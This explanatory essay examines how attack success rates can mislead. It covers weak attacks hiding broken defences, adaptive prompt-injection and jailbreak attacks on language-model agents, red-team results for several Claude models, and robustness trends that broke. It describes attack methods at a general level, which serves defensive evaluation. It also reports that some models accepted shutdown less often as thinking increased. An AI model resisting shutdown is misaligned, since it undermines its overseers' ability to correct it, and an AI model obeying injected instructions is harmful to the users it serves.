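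With the filter, the company's first failure comes after 2.4 hours on average, but there is still a 10% chance of one within the first 15 minutes. Readers may mistake the average for a guarantee that nothing will go wrong before then. Reporting the average time to the first failure also makes any busy service look dangerous. A system that fails once in 100 million uses would have the same 2.4-hour average as the company's assistant if it handled a billion uses a day.

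A company that could not survive one serious leak needs to know the worst case. Jones and colleagues warn that deliberately searching for it can turn up failures too rare to ever occur in use, which would cause needless alarm. A small test can also greatly understate the worst case. In the invented forecast, the worst of 1,000 queries fails 0.01% of the time, but the worst of a million fails 6.5% of the time.

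## When did a low attack success rate only reflect a weak attack?

The most effective hidden instruction that the email company's testers have found works 40% of the time, but a better one may exist. Every attack success rate has this limitation. If one attack breaks 2% of the test cases, the best possible attack must break at least those, and it may break every test case. A confidence interval around the 2% accounts for chance variation in that attack's results, but not for the possibility of a better attack.

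Over the past ten years, researchers have repeatedly reported attack success rates near zero that rose to 90% or more when someone attacked the same system harder.

### Defensive distillation

An attacker can often make an image classifier name the wrong object by changing a few pixels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) proposed a defence called distillation. The developer trains a network on labelled pictures, then trains a copy on the first network's probabilities, such as 90% for a seven and 10% for a one, instead of the labels. Distillation cut the success rate of their attack from about 96% to 0.5% on handwritten digits, and from about 88% to 5% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They concluded that it made networks much harder to fool.

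A year later, Carlini and Wagner tested the defence with new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time, with or without distillation.

The older attack chose which pixels to change by calculating how strongly each one affected the network's output. Distillation made those effects almost too small to calculate, so the attack succeeded only 0.5% of the time. That figure was accurate for this attack, but the network was still easy to fool.

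### Nine defences, then thirteen

Many later defences had the same flaw. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on hiding the information that standard attacks use, in some cases without their designers realising it. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of these seven completely and one partly. Robust accuracy for the six fell to between 0% and 9%.

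The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Athalye and colleagues could not push the better-known version, by Madry and colleagues, below its claimed robust accuracy of about 47% on CIFAR-10. A stronger set of automated attacks lowered that figure by another three points in 2020, a small drop compared with what the other defences lost. Bartoldson and colleagues used a descendant of this method to train their record-holding CIFAR-10 classifier.

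The designers of the defence that held up never claimed a failure rate near zero. They reported that an attacker could still fool it on about half of the images. It also protects only against the kind of alteration used in training.

By 2020, most researchers knew that they should attack their own defences adaptively, but knowing this didn't prevent weak attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' developers had tried to include adaptive attacks in their tests. The result shows that an attack meant to be adaptive can still miss a defence's weak point. It doesn't measure the share of all published defences that would fail, because the team chose the thirteen for teaching purposes. The team needed a different attack for each defence and warned that no automatic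 tool could replace this work.

### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of language models later made similar mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

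The original tests mostly reused published attacks that had worked on earlier models, or ran a general-purpose attack without adjusting it. Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that revised their attempts after seeing the results. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows some of their results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hidden instructions. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts at each case.

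| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Protect AI (a filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

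The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless defence tested against it on that model would have got a perfect score. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack, but most of that protection disappeared when the attacker could adapt.

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the number of attempts, since even an unchanged attack is more likely to succeed with 800 tries than with one. But the adaptive attacker rarely needed that many. In the cases it broke, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations in the table.

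Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences like Spotlighting do not make a model more robust. GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception, because Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise the rates for this model, but they did not test this. PIGuard had lower attack success rates, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks.

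They left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because hidden instructions can't change the plan and the attack would be bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The evidence that these agents resist the attack comes from their design rather than from failed attacks, as it would if the email assistant could no longer send files. This design works only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

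### A stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks, down from 7.03% for Opus 4.8. In a browser test with all safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

The reactions were enthusiastic. On his software blog, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more restrained, titling his post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

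In September, Anthropic published results from a second Gray Swan attacker, which had trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. Both attackers made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results with thinking turned on and without the filters that look for hidden instructions.

| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
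|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

The attack success rate rose 34-fold for Opus 5 and about 65-fold for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1, but it did much worse against the stronger attacker.

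Chance can't explain the change. Sonnet 5's 0.3% is about 24 successes in 8,000 attempts, with an ordinary 95% interval of 0.2% to 0.45%. Counting by scenario gives a much wider interval, 7% to 33%, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 90% of scenarios, well above that range.

The stronger attacker also reversed the apparent effect of thinking for both models. Against the earlier attacker, Sonnet 5 failed slightly more often with thinking than without it (0.3% vs. 0.15%), a difference of only about a dozen attempts. Against the stronger attacker, thinking lowered its failure rate from 40% to 19%. Opus 5 failed slightly less often with thinking against the earlier attacker (2.7% vs. 3.6%), but more often with thinking against the stronger one (91% vs. 85%).

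### Which model answered?

The reversal between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 occurred partly because many of the attacks went to a different model. With the earlier attacker, Anthropic's hacking filter redirected 95% of Fable 5.1's requests and 57% of Opus 5's to Opus 4.8, but none of Sonnet 5's. Fable 5.1's score of 9.26% therefore almost entirely measured Opus 4.8.

The stronger attacker's requests set off the filter less often. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of those sent to Fable 5.1, including every one that succeeded, which implies that it obeyed roughly nine in ten of the requests it answered. Some of the successful attacks on Opus 5 were against the model itself, but Anthropic does not report what share of requests went to the fallback model in this test, so readers can't divide the 90.93% between the two models. The figures are for whole products, each made up of a model, a filter and a fallback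 model.

Fallback answers probably also explain why Opus 5's rate against the earlier attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, because Anthropic began counting them in between. Sonnet 5, which had no fallback answers, scored almost the same in both months. Both September tests counted fallback answers and only the attacker changed, so the new attacker caused the jump from 2.68% to 90.93%. Sonnet 5's results are the clearest evidence of how a better attacker can affect a model's own answers, because none of them came from a fallback.

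With the filters for hidden instructions switched on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 16% against Sonnet 5 and 18% against Opus 5. With the earlier attacker, the order had been Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, all at about 2% or less. The new gaps are small for a test with 40 scenarios, so they are weak evidence for choosing one model over another. The filters had cut Sonnet 5's rate by 70% against the earlier attacker, but they cut it by only 19% against the stronger one.

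### More scenarios and more attacks

Testers can also strengthen an attack by adding to a fixed collection. Gray Swan did this with its benchmark of attacks from competitions like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. In July, the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%. In September, it had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the chance was 4.8%.

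That comparison mixes two changes, because the September run also included fallback answers. But the fallback answers were no easier to attack on this benchmark for either Fable model, so the added scenarios and attacks probably account for most of the rise. Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, scored 2.6% in July, and Fable 5 scored 6.5% in September. Both rates rose by a factor of about 2.5, so the harder benchmark did not change the order of the models.

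Even the higher figures come from attacks that nobody designed for these models. Competition attacks work best on the models the contestants were attacking, so Anthropic makes the comparison fairer by reporting only models that were not in the competitions. A contestant who could practise on Opus 5 might therefore succeed considerably more often than 4.8% of the time.

Revising a test doesn't always raise the attack success rate. In the browser test without safeguards, Opus 5's rate fell from 3.70% in July to 2.09% in September, after Anthropic changed the set of scenarios. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its report.

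### Why a smooth curve gives no protection

A developer who has a whole curve, with a steady decline and narrow intervals, may feel safer than one who has a single low number. But the curve depends on the attack at every point:

measured rate = v(x)·d(x)

Here v(x) is the share of cases that the best possible attack would break at resource level x, and d(x) is the share of those cases that the testers' attack finds. The developer wants v to fall, but a fall in d alone can produce the same curve of measured attack success.

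The email company measured attack success rates of 8%, 2% and 1.2% at three thinking times. The table shows two explanations that fit these results equally well. In one, the attack always finds a fifth of the weaknesses, and in the other, the best attack would break 90% of the emails at every thinking time.

| Thinking tokens | Measured rate | Emails the best attack would break, if the test finds a fifth | Share of weaknesses the test finds, if 90% of emails are breakable |
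|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 40% | 8.9% |
| 16,000 | 2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 64,000 | 1.2% | 6% | 1.3% |

If the first explanation is right, longer thinking makes the assistant almost seven times as robust, but if the second is right, it only helps the assistant recognise this particular set of clumsy emails. The counts are the same either way, so any curve fitted to them will have the same exponent, floor and interval. More trials would only measure the same product more precisely. Checking a forecast against a held-back result for the longest thinking time wouldn't help either, because that result comes from the same attack.

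A low attack success rate only reflected a weak attack in early tests of defensive distillation. The method has a setting called temperature, which controls how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. As Papernot and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, the attack success rate fell towards zero. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and how much they had to alter an image. Raising the temperature had gradually made the original attack fail without making the network harder to fool.

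A weak attack can also stop improving as the attacker makes more attempts, which can make the unbroken scenarios look unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search on 29 of their scenarios. It had broken 69% of them after 800 attempts, and most searches had stopped improving after 100 to 200. Human competitors together broke all 29, so the search had reached its own limit and not the limit of the defences. The comparison favours the humans, because there were often hundreds of them and only one run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

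An attack can also improve suddenly. The automated attacker scored poorly at first against Data Sentinel, a defence that plants a secret task to check whether the input has misled the model. Partway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked, and it improved rapidly from there. Testers who had stopped before then would have seen a low, flat curve.

### Signs that the attack is too weak

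Athalye and colleagues give several warning signs for image classifiers. They all rest on the fact that extra freedom can't make the best possible attacker worse. Testers should suspect a faulty attack if:

- an attacker with full access to the network does worse than one without it;
- an attack that improves its input over many steps does worse than one that takes a single step;
- random changes fool the network where the attack fails;
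- allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate;
- some images still survive when the attacker may change them without limit.

An attacker who may replace the whole image can always swap a picture of a cat for one of a dog, so the success rate has to reach 100%. If it levels off below that as the attacker is allowed to change more of the image, the limit comes from the attack. Text has no equally simple measure of how much an attacker has changed, but testers can still check whether giving the attacker more knowledge or more attempts raises the success rate.

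Testers can first run the attack on the undefended system. If it fails there too, as the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini did, the test can't measure the defence. They can then tell the attacker how the defence works. Doing so with the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B raised the automated attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. If a developer keeps these details secret during testing, the result depends partly on that secrecy and may not hold once attackers learn them.

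Running an attack for longer shows whether it is still improving, though the Data Sentinel result is a reason not to stop at the first plateau. Independent restarts also help, because the automated search's results varied a lot between runs. Using different kinds of attacker, including people, helps too. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand and publish it in a form that others can easily attack.

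The average success rate of human attackers is hard to interpret, though. In the competition, 29% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44% succeeded when Spotlighting protected it. Spotlighting may not have made the model easier to attack, since the mix of skilled and unskilled contestants can differ between challenges. Whether anyone succeeded is better evidence about the defence than the average success rate.

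Someone also has to read the successful attacks, because automated attackers sometimes earn a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grader. The test then makes the opposite mistake, and a sound defence looks broken. To guard against this, Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

A mistake in the set-up can also produce a low rate. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier reports had used thinking. In the computer-use test, the July rate for Opus 5 under that label was 0.39%, with successes in one of 14 scenarios. The corrected September rate was 3.57%, with successes in four scenarios. The September count also included fallback answers, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for the increase, since the rate with thinking fell over the same period.

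A defence can pass all of these checks and still have a weakness that nobody has found. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A low attack success rate is more convincing when capable people have tried hard to break the defence, so a report needs to describe the attack as carefully as the defence.

### Does the strongest attack exaggerate the danger?

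Anthropic says its stronger coding attacker reflects a "highly permissive threat model" rather than the attacks it expects in practice. Real attackers can rarely practise on their target or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Anthropic still considers this a useful stress test and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

This is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as the share of real attacks that would succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether a defence can be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not study how many resources a break should take. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be the majority. A sample of the attacks people are already sending may be more useful than the strongest available attack for estimating how many incidents to expect next month.

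However, a strong attack may not take much effort. One patient person could make the median of 13 to 110 attempts in Nasr and colleagues' results. An attacker can also practise on a separate account with the same product, so the victim never sees the failed attempts. One successful attack can then affect many victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

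The actual failure rate depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose 100,000 of the email company's messages contain hidden instructions. Of these, 99,900 are crude and work 0.01% of the time, so they cause about ten failures. The other 100 use the most effective instruction the company knows of, which works 40% of the time, so they cause about 40. The overall failure rate is only 0.05%, but the strong attack causes four fifths of the failures.

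If someone then publishes that instruction and its share of hostile emails rises from 0.1% to 10%, the company should expect about 4,000 failures from the same number of emails. The assistant would be as robust as before, and a test with the old crude attacks would still give a rate of 0.01%.

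## When did correctly measured robustness trends break?

A failure curve can mislead even if the attack is strong and the grader makes no mistakes. Testers may measure the failure rate correctly at every level they test, then find that it rises at the next level or on a slightly different kind of input. Researchers have seen this when they trained a model for longer, made it larger, or let it reason for longer.

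### A sudden collapse during training

Standard adversarial training alters each training image in several small steps, which makes training several times slower. A faster version takes one large step. Researchers had long dismissed this version as ineffective, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made it work in *Fast is better than free* by starting each step from a random point. Their classifier reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, compared with about 80 hours for the original method.

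They tested the finished classifiers with a much stronger attack than the one used in training. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they could also calculate the exact robust accuracy. It was 96.8%, compared with 97.5% measured using the attack, so the attack missed few of that network's weaknesses.

On CIFAR-10, the result depended on the size of the training step, which the table gives on the 255-step brightness scale.

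| Training step | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| 16, training stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% |

In a finer series of tests, robust accuracy rose as the step grew from 1 to 10 and dropped to zero above 11. A developer who had tested only steps up to 10 would have correctly measured a steady improvement. Accuracy on unaltered images did not reveal the drop, because the classifier with no robustness scored highest on them.

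Wong and colleagues call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. It takes only a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happened around epoch 13. Accuracy against the strong attack suddenly fell, while accuracy against the one-step training attack suddenly rose, so results from the training attack alone would have suggested that robustness had improved. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the classifier had learned to make the one-step attack useless without becoming harder to fool.

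Developers can detect the collapse by running a five-step attack on one small batch of training images after each epoch, then stop training and keep the last good version. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes but finds that they don't adequately explain how the collapse happens. *SORA* (2026) still treats the collapse as a problem for new training methods to overcome.

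### Robust error that fell and then rose

Standard adversarial training, which is slower, has a milder version of the problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked how often an attack fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier during training. The failure rate on test images fell to a low of 43.2% soon after epoch 100, when they first reduced the size of the training updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end. The failure rate on training images fell throughout.

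| Dataset | Lowest failure rate under attack | Failure rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest rates are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues picked them by looking at the test results. But with 10,000 test images, the standard error for CIFAR-10 is about half a percentage point, so luck can't explain a rise of eight points. The rise also surprised people because in ordinary training, test results usually keep improving for as long as training continues.

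This robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between methods. Researchers regarded a newer method, TRADES, as a substantial advance because its failure rate was 43.4%. That figure came from a version saved partway through training, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, the rate rose to 50.6%. When they stopped training the older method early, its failure rate was 43.2%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new training methods.

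They also tried changing the training schedule, the size of the network and the variety of the training images. Nothing worked better than stopping training early, although adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better network partway through training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is much weaker when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 2 steps instead of 8. A developer who studied only the weaker attacks could easily miss it.

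### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to new data

Developers often hope that a model that improves on the usual test will also improve on data from elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong support for this. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on one dataset that matched the training data and another from a different source, place or period.

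They plotted one accuracy against the other after converting both to a probit scale. On this scale, an accuracy becomes the number of standard deviations at which a bell curve has covered that share of its area, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The models then fell almost exactly on a straight line:

probit(accuracy on new data) = m·probit(ordinary accuracy) + k

With invented values of m = 1 and k = −0.5, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy would get 69% on the new data, and one with 98% would get 93%. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, and 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

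Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one, models had to spot tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on these samples.

In some conditions the trend reverses. For *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite photographs. They chose photographs in which the region of the world partly predicted the right label, and corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among classifiers that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with better ordinary accuracy did worse on new photographs. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when they stopped training before the classifier had memorised the wrong labels.

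They proved a result for a simple linear classifier that helps explain the reversal. Suppose the classifier uses m irrelevant features, each with a weight between τ and M. The new data shift these features against the weights by γ on average, with a spread of σ. If the classifier originally got an input right by a margin of at most C, the chance that the shift makes it wrong is at least:

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m·(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

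The bound holds when C is no larger than τ·γ·m. If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 5, the chance of an error is at least 46% with 20 irrelevant features and over 99.9% with 100. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, more training data always raised ordinary accuracy, so a plot of ordinary failures against training data would have shown only improvement. But when some labels were wrong, more training data also lowered accuracy on the shifted data, because the classifier relied on more irrelevant features.

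Later studies found similar problems. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type in training images from 0.75 to 0.9. The score for trucks rose by 4.2% on a test with the same bias and fell by 21% on a test without it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best model that reads both images and text scored 37.9% on questions where such misleading cues cause mistakes.

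Safety filters can have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but also the largest drop, 57.2 percentage points, while Granite-3.2-5B dropped only 6.3. Some filters may have been trained on the public prompts, in which case their scores on those prompts partly reflect memorization.

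### Larger language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. They used ten models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained each model to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, then attacked it by adding text to inputs it had classified correctly.

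On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, model size made no difference. Nearly all the Pythia models had at least 98% accuracy on the spam task without an attacker, so the results don't reflect a lack of ability.

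None of these classifiers had safety training. Howe and colleagues also tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 models on requests the models should refuse, and found that robustness rose steadily with size. Adversarial training also improved robustness at every size, cutting the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds.

That improvement depended on where the attacker put the text. The models had trained against text at the end of the input. When the attacker moved it slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, no model reliably resisted. A curve of attack success against training rounds, measured only with text at the end, would have been accurate for that position but a poor guide to the others.

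Size alone was also an unreliable predictor of robustness in other studies. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation (+0.11) between size and average attack success. Larger models were more vulnerable to two kinds of attack written in meaningful language, perhaps because they understood the attacks better. In the 2025 study of safety filters, the smaller filter was more accurate in two families (62.4% against 54.7%, and 59.9% against 48.4%), but two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

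### Go programs that search further ahead

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human. It improved with training and with the number of positions it searched before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to exploit its mistakes, using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had needed. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in most games:

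| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | KataGo's losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The 95% intervals for the last two results are about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so the last tenfold increase may have helped less or more than the table suggests. Either way, the loss rate was still far from zero at a search time few users would accept.

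KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those the adversary created. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. In one, the Go program KataGo continued training on adversarial positions. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move. Another defence alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in over 95% of games, but the last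 adversary won 42% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% when KataGo searched 512.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the adversaries beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness arises because a program trained mainly against itself never meets an opponent that plays very differently. They found that the repeated contests helped somewhat, making the final KataGo harder to exploit when it searched further.

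### Longer thinking that lowers accuracy

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer thinking usually made early OpenAI models more robust. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer thinking makes models perform worse. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics and asks how many fruits there are, to which the correct answer is always two.

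Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, got nearly all of these questions right without thinking and about 85% to 90% right with long thinking. With irrelevant computer code instead of mathematics, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With more thinking, OpenAI's o3 remained stable on the mathematics version and improved on the code version. Gema and colleagues set the amount of thinking in these tests, so Claude's declines are good evidence that longer thinking caused the errors.

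The researchers also let models choose how long to think, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In their most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest when the prompt contained five distractions. This is weaker evidence that longer thinking causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. When the researchers set the amount of thinking themselves, R1 showed no such decline on this task.

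Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but with longer thinking Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks held up with longer thinking.

Most of the 15 safety tasks showed flat or noisy results. The clearest decline was in a test that asked models how they felt about shutdown. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as thinking increased, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. These are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what a model would do. With so many combinations of task and model, a few clear trends might appear by chance.

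Newer models still sometimes keep reasoning after they reach the right answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) counts how often they then abandon it, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates extra thinking that only wastes time from thinking that causes mistakes. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six reasoning models and found that accuracy ended 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. Part of that gap may come from the method. The peak is the highest of many noisy estimates, so the final estimate would usually be lower even if the true accuracy never fell.

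Different training can remove the decline. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio question-answering model that did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps as well as correct answers, longer reasoning raised its accuracy to a peak of 76.5%.

### What the trends that held had in common

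Several trends in these studies did hold. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power, both before and after adversarial training. Miller and colleagues' straight lines held for models that shared almost nothing except their training data. The table shows where the other trends held and where they broke.

| Trend | Where it held | Where it broke |
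|---|---|---|
| Larger training steps raise robust accuracy | Steps of 1 to 10 | Steps above 11 |
| More adversarial training lowers test failures | About the first 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 | Later epochs |
| Better ordinary accuracy means better accuracy on new data | Many image datasets | A new hospital; memorised wrong labels |
| Larger models are more robust | Film reviews | Spam |
| More training and search make KataGo harder to beat | Ordinary opponents | Trained adversaries, which still won most games |
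| Longer thinking maintains or improves accuracy | Standard arithmetic | Counting with distractions |

Only the two training trends broke because researchers increased the resource too far. The others broke when the data, task or opponent changed, often at resource levels that researchers had already tested. Testing higher resource levels under the original conditions would not have revealed those breaks. Keeping the inputs fixed doesn't guarantee that a trend will hold either, since both kinds of overfitting appeared on an unchanged dataset.

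How far a trend is extrapolated is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it will hold. Robust accuracy fell from 46% to zero when the training step grew by a factor of 1.6, whereas some forecasts of language-model loss held when computing power grew by a factor of more than 300. The width of the tested range matters more clearly, because a narrow range can hide a real trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared two studies of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The study with a narrow range of models showed no trend, while the one with a wider range showed a clearer improvement.

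Trying too few training settings can also make a trend seem to break, because it worsens the smallest models' results most. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

An explanation of a trend is most useful when it predicts where the trend will fail. Sanyal and colleagues could restore the positive relation by removing the wrong labels or stopping training before the classifier memorised them. The hypothesis that McDonald and colleagues tested predicts that longer thinking will help least in models that start with little robustness. But an explanation doesn't always provide a fix. Go experts understand the positions that KataGo misjudges and can easily teach a beginner to avoid the mistake, but KataGo still made it after about 17 months of training that included such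 positions.

### How often do trends break?

A list of famous breaks is very little evidence of how often robustness trends break. If researchers had measured 1,000 trends, a 1% break rate would produce ten striking cases and a 50% rate would produce 500, so a survey that describes six is consistent with either rate. Some researchers also look for breaks on purpose, as Gema and colleagues did when they designed their tasks, which can make breaks seem more common than they are. Publication bias works in the other direction, because a clean curve is easier to publish than a messy one.

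The closest thing to a base rate comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho, who checked whether performance on each of the 46 tasks in an earlier study of language models improved predictably as the models' general prediction error fell. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to predict or showed no trend. If the 46 were a random sample of tasks, the 95% interval for the predictable share would be about 25% to 55%.

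That is a reason to check each trend instead of assuming it will continue, but 61% is not the chance that a robustness trend will break, because the tasks measured ordinary abilities with no attacker and some of the unpredictable results were sudden improvements. Whether a task counts as predictable also depends on the set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in another that used much of the same training data. To estimate how often robustness trends break, researchers would have to choose a set of trends before knowing the outcomes, then report every one.

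## How should a result with a possible floor be reported?

Every failure curve supports some claims better than others, so researchers can state the well-supported claims firmly and hedge only the weaker ones.

Suppose the email company tests a new version of its assistant on 2,000 emails at each of five thinking times. The attacker gets one attempt per email.

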